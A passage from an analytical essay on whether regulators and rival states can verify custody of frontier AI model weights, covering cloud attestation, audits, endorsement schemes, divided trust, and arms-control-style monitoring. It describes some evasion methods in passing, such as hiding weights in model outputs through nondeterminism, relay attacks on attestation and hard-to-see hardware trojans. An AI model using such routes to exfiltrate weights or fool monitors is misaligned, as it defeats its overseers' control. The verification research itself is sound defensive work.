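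Google's position has improved in one respect during 2026. Its reports used to contain no evidence that a server was in a Google building, so someone could imitate a Google server in a basement. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* now describes two checks for Intel machines. In the first, a tool reads the processor's unique identifier from Intel's certificate and looks it up in a public registry, where Google lists the host's location and the date it last provisioned the host's certificates. For the second, Google puts a hash of the tenant's project number, zone and machine number into Intel's signed report, so nobody can pass off one machine's report as another's.

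The basement server would fail the registry check because its processor is not listed. But Google runs the registry and could list a processor it does not possess.

These checks do not cover the GPU, where most of the weights would be. CENSUS tested early-access Google machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100s. The main attestation steps worked as expected, but the chain depended on firmware that outsiders could not verify.

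### Five offerings compared

Eisoldt and colleagues compared the three cloud providers with the largest market shares, Amazon (31%), Microsoft (20%) and Google (12%). For each offering, they asked which key signs the evidence, whether the evidence identifies the particular virtual machine, which measurements a customer can reproduce, and which software the customer has to accept without seeing it. They assumed that the manufacturer's hardware worked and treated the operator as untrusted.

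That assumption led them to exclude Nitro Enclaves, because Amazon is both hardware vendor and operator there. They also left out Azure's Intel machines, which were still in preview, and Google's Confidential Space, a service for running containers (packaged applications), because it relied on an older AMD technology. Five offerings remained:

| Offering | Tenant gets the report directly from hardware | Tenant can rebuild the measured firmware | Launch evidence identifies the particular machine | Parties the tenant must trust |
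|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machine, AMD | No | No | No | AMD, Microsoft |
| Azure containers, AMD | Yes | No | No | AMD, Microsoft |
| AWS virtual machine, AMD | Yes | Yes | No | AMD, Amazon |
| Google virtual machine, AMD | Yes | No | No | AMD, Google |
| Google virtual machine, Intel | Yes | No | Yes | Intel, Google |

Eisoldt and colleagues write that most cloud offerings make users rely on the provider to perform attestation. In all five they examined, users had to trust the provider, though for different reasons. Amazon did best on firmware because it publishes the source and customers can reproduce the hash. But a closed Amazon tool modifies the customer's disk image before launch, and the customer cannot retrieve the modified image. AMD's report does not cover the operating system, so a customer who has verified the firmware still cannot know what software it started.

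The study dates from early 2025, before Google's registry. In Suzaki's tests a year later, Azure's evidence still came through the virtual TPM, which suggests that the basic arrangement had not changed.

Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that products like these are, strictly speaking, superfluous, because their purpose was to exclude the provider. Some customers cannot compromise on excluding it. The German body gematik, which sets requirements for electronic patient records, insists that the infrastructure provider be technically unable to reach the cryptographic keys. Other customers, such as banks that pool data to detect money laundering, worry more about each other and may be willing to treat the cloud as a neutral party.

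The findings support Glaze's claim that customers already trust their operators, but they do not show that customers have to trust them with so much. Amazon has shown that a large provider can publish firmware that others can rebuild, although Glaze notes that this firmware is based on a 2022 release and is not well maintained. Microsoft once tested a service that let customers bring their own firmware, but too few wanted to maintain it. Glaze estimates that a provider would need at least $20 million to build such a service and $1 million a year to run it. A frontier lab and its cloud provider could easily afford this, so a regulator could reasonably require the service. A lab can also rent a bare-metal server and install its own software. The operator would still control the building in either case, and this is the hardest part of the argument to answer.

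### What outside auditors examined

Operators offer independent audits as a partial substitute for software that customers can inspect themselves. In the best-known audit, AWS hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity company, in late 2022 to review the architecture of its Nitro system and specific claims about its security (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*).

Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists seven claims that NCC Group's review supported, including that no AWS employee can log in to a host, that no administrative interface gives access to customer content on a host, and that hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service. NCC Group found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" these claims "as a matter of design".

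A design review can show that the plans contain no route for a rogue administrator, but it cannot show that every server follows those plans, or will still follow them three years later. Amazon's claims also concern what individual employees can do, while the company's own decisions matter most for a custody claim. If Amazon's management decided to deploy a hypervisor that copied memory, the authorised service could deliver it, signed and tested, without contradicting the claim about how software reaches the hosts.

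NCC Group (2025) tested Confidential Space on Intel TDX for Google, mostly in a production environment with some unreleased features switched on. The testers attacked the exchange between the virtual machine and the verifiers run by Google and Intel, reviewed the machine's configuration and read the source code of the launcher, the program that starts the customer's container. In an earlier review of the same product, NCC Group assessed the design from Google's documents and its engineers' replies.

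Such audits are stronger evidence than an operator's unsupported word, since an outside company with its own reputation at stake has looked for faults. But the operator commissions the work and supplies much of the material. To use an audit as evidence about today's weights, a regulator would have to know that the software now running is the software the auditors reviewed. An auditor could help by publishing hashes of that software, which a tenant could compare with the measurements in an attestation.

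### An operator's word about itself

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that an operator's signature on a statement about itself adds no independent evidence, because a dishonest operator would sign too. One reader of *Physical integrity* similarly complained that the first half of the post explains why TEEs cannot be trusted, while the second half seems to recommend trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon instead.

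The engineer answered that the hardware fails when an attacker has physical control of the machine, and that a large operator's data centre keeps attackers out. Google's sites have armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. An insider who wanted to attach equipment to a server would have to get it into the building, install it on a live machine and retrieve the data. Several people would probably know, and any of them could talk or leave evidence. On this argument, a checker relies on how hard it is for many employees to keep a crime secret, and doesn't have to assume that the company is virtuous.

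The argument is good for physical theft at a large cloud but weaker for attacks through software. The engineer concedes this, because one insider with privileged access might compromise the firmware build process or the ACPI tables. The engineer also accepts that guards can't protect against a government order. A false custody statement might be even easier to produce than a software attack, because an employee could add an entry to a registry without knowing it was false. Nobody would have to get past a guard, and there might be no witness who understood what had happened.

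An operator's signed statement is still useful to a regulator with the power to inspect. It identifies a processor and its location, so an inspector can check that the processor is there, and the regulator can use the statement as evidence against the company if it isn't. The argument for trusting an operator because of its guards and potential whistleblowers is much weaker when a lab runs its own data centre, because those people then work for the company whose claim is in question.

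## The case for dividing trust among several parties

A checker who relies on the manufacturer or the operator ultimately depends on one company's signature. Some engineers, many of whom build blockchain services for users who don't trust one another, think no single company should have that power. They want a false custody claim to be possible only if several parties are dishonest.

Some illustrative arithmetic shows the attraction. Suppose each signer has a 2% chance of being corrupt, meaning that it would sign a false statement. If the checker requires two signatures on the same statement, and the signers are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is:

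0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 = 0.04%

Suppose each company has a 2% chance of being corrupt, independently of the other. The real probabilities are unknown, but in this example a second signature cuts the risk fifty-fold, from 2% to 0.04%, provided both signers vouch for the same fact. If one company vouches for the chip and another for the building, and the custody claim needs both statements to be true, either company can make the claim false. The chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, which is worse than trusting one company for everything. Several proposals that add a "second root of trust" have this problem.

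### Endorsing a server's owner

Intel has proposed a standard format for operator endorsements, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), defined in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). *Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, a company that builds trading infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, explains how a cloud provider would use the format.

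Each processor has a permanent registration number, which the provider records in an inventory. When the assembled server first starts, it generates a second number, the Platform Instance Identity, and Intel signs a manifest linking this identity to the processors inside. The provider checks the processors against its inventory and signs an endorsement that states the identity, the owner's name and a period of validity. The hardware then includes the identity in every attestation report. A verifier looks for an endorsement with the same identity and passes the owner's name to the checker.

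Like Google's registry, this check would catch a server in somebody's basement, but it is weaker if the server used to be in a data centre. A provider that sells a machine should first factory-reset it, which generates a new identity, so the old endorsement no longer matches. But Flashbots points out that a thief could skip the reset, or a corrupt operator could hand over the machine without one. The machine would then keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the provider intervened.

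Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods for endorsements, but Intel's software defaults to five years. The endorsement format also has no built-in way to cancel a single endorsement. A provider can revoke its signing certificate, but this cancels every other endorsement under that certificate too.

The format also leaves the checker to decide whose endorsements to accept, and the signer may be a different company from the owner. A POE does not protect the checker from a dishonest Intel either. Intel issues the certificate that contains the platform identity, so it could certify a second key under the same identity, and the provider's genuine endorsement would match that key too.

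### Sending people to look

Some operators can't or won't sign endorsements, so the Proof of Cloud alliance, a group of companies and blockchain projects, sends people to check those operators' servers instead. These witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine, and the alliance records the machine's hardware identifier in a registry. Several members validate and sign each entry, according to zkVerify (2025), a member that checks cryptographic proofs.

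This comes closer to the two-signature calculation, because several parties vouch for the same fact after someone has inspected the machine. It is slow, since somebody has to verify each processor. An inspection also establishes only where a server was on the day of the visit, so it can't confirm a claim about where the weights are now.

Members have overstated what the system currently does. Phala, a cloud company that rents out servers with TEEs, advertises that customers can confirm where every machine is and detect immediately when one has been moved. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that only the human inspections were operating in 2026. The alliance had specified continuous monitoring but not deployed it, and the public could not yet query the registry. Phala also belongs to the alliance that vouches for its servers, so anyone checking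 a server would want to know which other members had signed and whether they had anything to lose by refusing.

### Tying a virtual machine to its host

The alliance's planned second stage uses Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a design from *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to stop an attacker who has an Intel server in a basement and rents a server in a reputable data centre. The attacker runs the confidential virtual machine in the basement, where it gets a report from Intel's hardware. When the checker asks for evidence of location, the attacker forwards the request to the rented server, whose physical TPM has a certificate from the cloud provider. The checker then has two genuine pieces of evidence that describe different machines.

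DCEA ties the two together in four steps:

1. As the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the host's software, including the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, and stores the results in the server's physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match an approved configuration. The physical TPM signs a statement vouching for this key, and the cloud provider's certificate vouches for the physical TPM.
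3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its own attestation report.
4. The checker sends a fresh challenge and receives the attestation report and a signed report from the virtual TPM. It confirms that both answer the challenge, that the key matches the hash and that the start-up measurements agree.

If the basement machine uses its own virtual TPM, its report contains the hash of the wrong key. If the attacker alters the rented server's software to relay requests, the server's measurements change and its signing key stops working.

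Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that the design resists an attacker who controls all the software on the host. They built a prototype on Google's bare-metal Intel servers. The design needs registers for later start-up measurements, which AMD's current technology lacks. The guarantee is weaker on an ordinary rented virtual machine, because the provider runs the virtual TPM and must be trusted to behave properly.

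The proof assumes the chipmakers are honest and the cloud provider doesn't tamper with its own hardware. Much like Glaze, Rezabek and colleagues justify the second assumption by arguing that an attack would damage the provider's business. They treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, which it would not be if it shared an owner with the lab.

POE identifies the server's owner, while DCEA also shows whether the host's software is in an approved state. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in a workshop paper also called *Mind the Gap*, conclude that neither is enough on its own. They note that both depend on the provider's inventory records and maintenance, so a colluding operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building.

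Combining them would give better evidence about the host, but neither provides a second, independent check on the chip. If Intel were willing to certify false keys, it could produce the virtual machine's report itself and rent a real server to supply the TPM evidence. A dishonest provider could certify a TPM in a building with no guards. The two companies vouch for different parts of the claim, as in the 4% example.

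### Second opinions on the evidence

A checker can get an independent second opinion on whether an attestation report passes verification. Two organisations, neither of them the lab or the operator, could each run a verifier and apply the same policy to the same evidence. If the key-release service requires a pass from both, one corrupt verifier cannot turn a failure into a pass. An auditor, a university or a regulator could run Trustee or Veraison, which are open-source verifiers.

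The two verifiers would need different code as well as different owners. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that both Trustee and Veraison use a separate plug-in for each type of hardware, and that such plug-ins rely on large libraries like OpenSSL, which has had serious bugs in how it handles certificates. A forged certificate that exploited a bug in a shared library could fool both organisations.

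TrustMee makes it easier to see who wrote the checking code. The machine being checked identifies a small program that can interpret its evidence. The verifier runs this program in a sandbox, applies its own policy and signs a result that includes the program's hash and, where available, its author's key. Anyone who receives the result can then reject it if it came from unfamiliar code. In tests with AMD's evidence, the design added less than 3 milliseconds when the host accelerated the cryptography.

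But the hardware vendor would normally write and sign the checking program. And if the manufacturer properly signs a false certificate, every verifier will accept it, however many a checker uses.

### Public logs and co-signing witnesses

Whoever supplies the expected firmware measurements could approve a special version for a single victim. A public log makes this harder to hide. The log's operator adds the hash of each firmware release to a list and combines them into one root hash, which changes with every addition. Short mathematical proofs can then show that an entry is in the list and that nobody has deleted or altered earlier entries. If verifiers reject any firmware that isn't in the log, a company must publish a backdoored version's hash before using it.

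For Private Cloud Compute, Apple logs the measurements of its production software, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements appear in the log. Apple could still log a bad release, but researchers can at least see that the release exists and ask for the binary.

A dishonest log operator could show one list to the victim and another to everyone else. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta et al., 2016) describes a system, CoSi, that addresses this. An authority sends each statement to a large group of independent witnesses before issuing it. Each witness checks what it can, records the statement and contributes to one compact joint signature. Users reject any statement that too few witnesses have signed. A prototype collected signatures from more than 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds.

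Somebody who stole the authority's key could not use it in secret, because the witnesses would have a record of every statement signed with it. This protects firmware well, since one suspicious witness can raise the alarm and others can examine the same file.

Witness signatures do much less to support a statement about physical custody. If an operator declares that a server is in its building, 8,000 witnesses can confirm that the operator made the declaration, but none of them can see the server. Their signatures create a permanent public record, which would help an inspector later if the declaration were false. But they don't reduce the chance that it is false to anywhere near the product of 8,000 small probabilities.

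### Connecting a program to its source code

A log can show that everyone received the same program, but somebody still has to confirm that the program was built from source code that people can read. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source gets an identical file. If ten groups rebuilt the lab's serving software, one honest group would be enough to expose a mismatch with the logged program.

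Many commercial programs fail this test for mundane reasons. Arko and Asad (2026) explain in *Kettle* that compilers insert the time, linkers record file locations, and parallel processes finish in a different order on each run. A single such component prevents a match.

Arko and Asad's alternative is an attested build inside a TEE. The developer sends source code to a confidential virtual machine. Kettle's software records hashes of the source, the libraries and the compiler, builds the program and records the hash of the result. The machine puts a hash of this record into its attestation report, which AMD's or Intel's hardware signs. A checker verifies one signature and compares a few hashes without compiling the program. Someone still has to verify the build machine's own software, so Arko and Asad made it reproducible.

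A lab that wants to keep its serving code secret could have an auditor read the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish its hash. An attested build would then connect that hash to the program that handles the weights.

But with an attested build, the checker must again trust the chipmaker. Arko and Asad list AMD's and Intel's signing keys among the things a verifier must trust. A dishonest chipmaker could sign both a false record of the build and a false report from the machine that runs the program. Reproducible builds don't have this weakness, so they are the better choice where the software allows them.

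### Opening up the chip

Open hardware projects try to reduce how much trust a chip requires. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra, an open design for the small block inside a processor that holds the chip's identity key and takes the first measurement. Outsiders can read the block's circuit design and its first program, which on most chips they have to trust without seeing.

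Caliptra also gives the server's owner some protection from the manufacturer. The owner can require its own signature on the block's firmware as well as the manufacturer's, so neither can change that firmware alone. The owner can also add its own random value to the secret from which the chip derives later keys, so a manufacturer that had kept a copy of the factory secret could not calculate those keys. But when the owner is the lab, these controls protect the lab and do little for a regulator who distrusts the lab.

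Google and the non-profit company lowRISC lead OpenTitan, an open design for a complete security chip. In both projects, outsiders can study the design but can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches it. The company that makes the chip still issues its identity certificate, so it could issue a false one.

The Trustless TEE Initiative hopes to remove more of this dependence. *Physical integrity* describes three parts. The first is a signing chip that doesn't store its key but regenerates it from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The second is IRIS, a method for inspecting a chip's circuits without damaging it, and the third is a complete new TEE. The signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and the new TEE still needs a feasibility study. A regulator judging a custody claim this year can't use any of the three.

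The mechanisms differ widely in how ready they are:

| Mechanism | Available in 2026 | Only specified or still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership endorsements | Google's registry for its own Intel servers; an early Intel tool | Routine POEs from many operators, carried inside the attestation report |
| Proof of Cloud alliance | Human inspections | TPM checks and continuous monitoring |
| DCEA | A research prototype on Google Cloud | General support from cloud providers |
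| Independent verifiers | Trustee and Veraison | TrustMee, a research prototype |
| Firmware logs and co-signing | Apple's log; witnesses for some open-source software logs | Co-signing as a condition for chipmakers' firmware and certificates |
| Verifiable builds | Reproducible firmware at Amazon; Kettle's open-source tools | Reproducible firmware at Google and Microsoft |
| Open roots of trust | Published Caliptra and OpenTitan designs; OpenTitan chips | A complete open TEE |

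The Intel tool is at an early stage. Its first version extracted the identities that an endorsement needs, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a notice by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum. Google's registry is further along, and Flashbots has added support for Google's provenance checks to its verification software.

### More holders make a secret weaker

The discussion so far concerns the integrity of a statement, which more checkers can improve because one honest party is enough to expose a lie. If five independent parties check the same fact and each has, for illustration, a 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all five are corrupt is about three in a billion.

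Secrecy behaves in the opposite way. If five companies each hold a complete copy of the same weights, one corrupt company is enough to leak them. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096 = 9.6%

*Physical integrity* also distinguishes between catching wrong results and keeping secrets. Running the same job with more operators makes a wrong result easier to catch, because a single honest operator's output will differ from it, but each additional operator that holds a secret is another place it could leak from. A lab that spread its model across five clouds to avoid depending on one would therefore make theft more likely.

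A lab can make a leak less likely by splitting the model key among several holders. Suppose five holders each have one share, and any three shares can reconstruct the key. A leak then requires at least three corrupt holders. If each holder independently has a 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance of a leak falls to about 0.008%. The key also remains usable if two holders go offline or refuse to cooperate.

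Phala proposes a version of this for its network, in which a group of machines jointly manages a root secret and an attacker would typically need to control two-thirds of them. The machines use multi-party computation, which lets them calculate with shares of the secret without combining them. The machines also run in TEEs, as a second barrier against collusion.

This works well for a key, which is small and which the machines use only occasionally. The weights are much harder to protect. Once the share-holders have approved a release, the serving machine has the whole key and decrypts the whole model, so anyone who can read that machine's memory can copy the weights without any shares. Running the model itself by multi-party computation would avoid this, but *Physical integrity*, written by a Ritual engineer, warns that such methods are slower, reduce throughput and add network traffic.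 These drawbacks would probably make it impractical for a frontier model.

A sensible arrangement would therefore have several organisations verify the evidence and share control of the key, while keeping the readable weights on as few machines as the service needs.

### How independent the signers are

The calculation that gave 0.04% assumed that one signer's corruption had nothing to do with the other's. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is also a 1% chance that a single government order reaches both signers and compels them to sign. The chance of a false statement with both signatures becomes:

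0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0104 = 1.04%

A small common risk makes the false statement about 26 times as likely. Adding a third signer that the same order can reach barely helps, because the total probability stays just above 1%. If the order cannot reach the third signer, and that signer has an independent 2% chance of being corrupt, the total falls to about 0.02%. A checker should therefore care less about the number of signatures than about whether any one event could produce all of them.

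By that standard, many of the obvious combinations are poor. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American companies, so a foreign checker who has a report from Intel and an endorsement from Google is relying on two signers in one jurisdiction. One company may also own part of another. AMD and NVIDIA both rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make their most advanced chips. Caliptra is a widely shared design, so a flaw in it would affect every manufacturer that used it, though more people would have had the chance to find the flaw first.

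The Proof of Cloud alliance has members in several countries, which helps divide trust, but they share a commercial interest in customers believing that servers with TEEs are safe. The alliance says that it governs and maintains its registry itself, so a checker who relies on the registry has to trust the alliance's rules for admitting members and correcting entries. *Physical integrity* acknowledges that anyone who uses endorsements is trusting the endorser.

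Requiring every signer to approve a key release also lets any one of them shut down the service by refusing, and a foreign signer chosen for its independence might do so in a political dispute. Requiring only three of five signatures reduces this danger, but it lets three corrupt signers approve a false statement.

The hardest problem in dividing trust is finding a second party that knows enough to check the first party's claims. Independent engineers can rebuild firmware, and inspectors from several countries can visit a data centre, but only the manufacturer knows which secret keys it put into its chips. A foreign witness could co-sign every certificate that NVIDIA issues without being able to tell whether the key being certified is in a GPU or in a file on a laptop.

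## The case that rivals cannot rely on either

If the United States and China agreed to limit their most capable AI systems, each would have to check labs whose chips, data centres and staff were under the other's control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the worst-case assumption that the chip designer, the chip factory, the cloud provider and the lab may all deceive the checker together, coordinated by their government. A second signature is little help to either state if every available signer is on the other side.

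The study, a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. It asks how a state could confirm that a rival was using thousands of AI chips only as declared. This is a different question from who can read a file of weights. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could build six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device outside them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until research advances substantially.

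The chip's own features, including attestation, would give the most precise evidence because the chip handles the code and data directly. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. Some hardware flaws can only be fixed by replacing the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Securing the chips is even harder if their manufacturer is hostile.

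### When the rival designs the chip

A hostile manufacturer could publish false specifications. If a chip is faster than specified, a lab can do the declared work and use the spare capacity for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones, which gives a rough estimate of their speed. For a precise figure, the checker would cut chips open, work out how many operations they perform per clock cycle and measure the clock speed from their electromagnetic emissions. For weight custody, a false memory size would matter more than a false speed, because undisclosed memory could hold a copy of the weights.

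The manufacturer could also hide a function in the design, such as a circuit that leaks decrypted weights when it receives a particular input. To rule this out, the checker needs to know that the published design contains no such function and that the physical chips match it. Experts can attack the design and, for small parts, prove mathematically that the circuit does only what it should. To check that the chips match the design, a laboratory strips a random sample of them layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope and reconstructs the circuit.

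Chip companies already use this kind of scanning to investigate failures and in intellectual property disputes. But it destroys the sample, and a modern chip can have 100 layers. Baker and colleagues propose working on many copies in parallel and scanning only the security block, but they list comparing a scanned layout with the published design as one of the field's unsolved problems.

Later work suggests that better microscopes won't be enough. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) examined images of four chips with feature sizes from 90 to 28 nanometres. In all four, they found pairs of standard circuit blocks that perform different functions but look almost identical. Most pairs consisted of a function and its opposite. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres, and current AI chips have much finer features. Dorschel and colleagues used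 one such pair to design a back door in a small open-source processor. The back door would give an attacker extra privileges, and this kind of inspection would miss it.

Designers can avoid the confusable blocks with little overhead, so an agreement could require them to. But Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design had no back door when it left the design company, so their method can detect one added at the factory but not one that the design company itself put in. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available defences from design to production and found that no single technique gives enough protection.

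Even a chip with no back door when it is made can be compromised later if the manufacturer can still sign firmware. Baker and colleagues propose revoking the manufacturer's key and, where feasible, letting the checker approve firmware instead. This is the most mature of their remedies, since revoking keys is routine in cryptographic systems. However, nobody can electronically update the start-up program in a chip's read-only memory, so a back door there would survive the change of keys. The checker must also make sure that the manufacturer has not kept copies of the chips' own secret keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates secure signing on AI chips as moderately feasible within one to three years. Many chips can already sign, but it is unclear how well they would resist a capable attacker.

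The state that owns the chips would have its own objection, because a rival that could approve firmware alone might use that power for sabotage. Requiring both sides to sign the firmware, similar to the dual signing in Caliptra, would be easier to accept.

The last problem is that a hostile manufacturer could supply the hash of a malicious program as the reference measurement. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could create the reference measurements together by emulating a proper start-up on a machine that keeps each side's secrets private. They offer this only as a possibility, and it requires a machine that the checker already has some other reason to trust.

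Baker and colleagues leave room for secure AI chips in the long term, but a later working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya doubts that states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments or even their own.

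### What nuclear inspectors learned about their instruments

Cankaya's pessimism comes partly from arms control. A nuclear inspector wants to know that a detector's readings are accurate, while the host wants to know that it isn't recording secrets about the host's weapons. Both have to accept the instrument, but the precautions each side takes can give that side a chance to tamper with it.

Under New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, an inspecting side that provided its own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly disassemble the equipment during an eight-hour examination, with the inspector present, and stored it between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls such access a prime opportunity for the host to tamper with the equipment, and says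 that confirming the equipment's integrity remains an open problem in arms control.

Simple instruments have worked better. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors used a radiation detector that could distinguish missile types by their neutron emissions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Much inspection is even simpler. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspectors counting items, measuring them with tape measures and tipping cans of nuclear material to test their weight.

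Cankaya writes that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, American and Russian negotiators never agreed on a chip design, although each side felt safe enough with its domestic chips.

That history supports having the two sides share only parts simple enough for both to inspect, while each does the complicated checking on its own computers. It offers less support for verifying custody, because inspectors cannot count copies of a file the way they count missiles. Baker and colleagues chose to track computing power partly because stored data takes up so little space.

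### Evidence from outside the chip

Five of the six layers would still provide some evidence if the chip's own reports were worthless. Their value for weight custody varies a great deal:

| Layer | How it works | Value for weight custody |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Devices record data moving between machines or out of the building | High, if every route out has a tap |
| Physical sensors | Meters compare power use, heat or electromagnetic signals with the declared work | Low, because copying a file takes almost no computing power |
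| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to the checker in confidence | Good for rules that many staff would see broken, poor for one secret copy |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers expose false declarations | Similar, but depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Could reveal a copy at an undeclared site |

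Baker and colleagues think that only chip features and network taps might be able to verify that a frontier model remains contained. They doubt that staff reports or sensors would reliably reveal a small deployment, because it needs few people and could fall within the sensors' margin of error. A stored copy that nobody is running would be even harder to find.

Rivals would still have to trust the devices outside the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor could enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, but both sides would then have to trust the smaller processor instead. Baker and colleagues would keep such devices as simple as possible, publish the designs and let the host take apart a random sample.

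Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. Their device sits on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It removes ways for a sender to hide a message, such as in unused packet fields or small variations in timing. It then hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the checker.

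An optical splitter, essentially two strands of glass fused together, gives the host a copy of everything the checker receives, so the host can confirm that only hashes are leaving. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

Later, the checker picks some of the hashes and asks for the original data. The host gives the data to a sealed cluster, which checks that they match the hashes and re-runs the work to test the lab's account. In Cankaya's version, the cluster has at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and it releases a result only if they agree. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly proposes combining single-purpose devices in data centres with a facility that both sides have verified.

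For weight custody, the attraction is that a lab couldn't quietly send the file out over a monitored cable. But it might hide the weights in the model's answers. Re-running a model doesn't always give exactly the same output, because of small rounding differences, so the sealed cluster has to tolerate some deviation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a lab could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the worst case is:

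200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be smuggled out in under three days. An accomplice would only have to pose as many customers and save the answers. Most of this channel would close if the lab made its outputs exactly repeatable, and Cankaya and colleagues point to recent software from the Chinese lab DeepSeek as evidence that this is practical at scale. The remaining channels would be far smaller. Faked hardware failures, for example, could carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

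Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but not built it. They think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device would work only if the monitored cables were the only way for data to leave, so guards would have to stop people from leaving with storage drives, and sensors would have to detect hidden radio signals. None of this would reveal a copy the lab had made before the device arrived.

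Cankaya's working paper also describes a way to show that a particular machine has no copy of the weights left. The checker fills the machine's memory and drives with random data that cannot be compressed, then requests randomly chosen pieces back within a strict time limit. A machine that returns them all on time has no room for the weights. Filling the main memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives hours. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun early experiments. The test depends on knowing how much memory the machine has, so a manufacturer's false specification could defeat it.

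Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and there are many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that labs should regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the checker, so that the employer cannot tell who has reported something. Financial rewards and offers of asylum might encourage more people to report.

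Staff could be particularly good witnesses to a lab's everyday security. If a lab claimed that no engineer could log in to a machine with readable weights, hundreds of engineers might know whether that was true. They would be much less likely to know about a backup made by two trusted colleagues. As AI takes over more engineering work, fewer people will be there to notice anything.

Intelligence agencies don't need a lab's cooperation to check its claims, but Baker and colleagues warn that better security for AI systems could make spying on them harder. A lab that protected its weights perfectly would also keep out a foreign agency trying to confirm those claims.

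### Does a domestic regulator need this much proof?

Most regulators and auditors aren't dealing with a hostile state that controls a whole supply chain. Baker and colleagues accept that their scenario is unusual, and several security experts they interviewed said it differed from the threats they normally consider. They also accept that many of the precautions become unnecessary once the checker trusts someone. A regulator that trusts NVIDIA has no reason to slice up its chips, and demanding such proof from every lab would cost a lot and reduce risk only slightly.

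The objection is right about chip scanning, but some of the other measures are useful even without such extreme suspicion. A domestic regulator could run a whistleblower programme now and eventually put a network tap in a lab's data centre, using equipment from a supplier it trusted. Ilhan and colleagues propose matching the level of assurance to how critical a chip is, with neutral third parties doing the verification. A regulator could treat labs similarly, reserving the most intrusive checks for the models whose theft would do the most harm.

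Cankaya adds that even rival states don't need perfect detection if a cheat wants to stay hidden. Cheating is a bad bet when:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If a false custody claim were worth $100 million to a lab and a regulator had a 10% chance of exposing it, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the lab. This reasoning applies better to hidden training runs than to hidden copies, because auditors checking at random have many chances to find a run that lasts for months, while an employee who walks out with a drive has to avoid detection only once.

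What a regulator can verify also depends on its jurisdiction. An American regulator checking an American lab may be able to inspect the manufacturer and the operator too. A European regulator checking the same lab might not consider the United States a rival, but it would have much less power to check the American companies' claims. China has already had a dispute with NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the company's chips.

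## Could a manufacturer issue a false attestation unnoticed?

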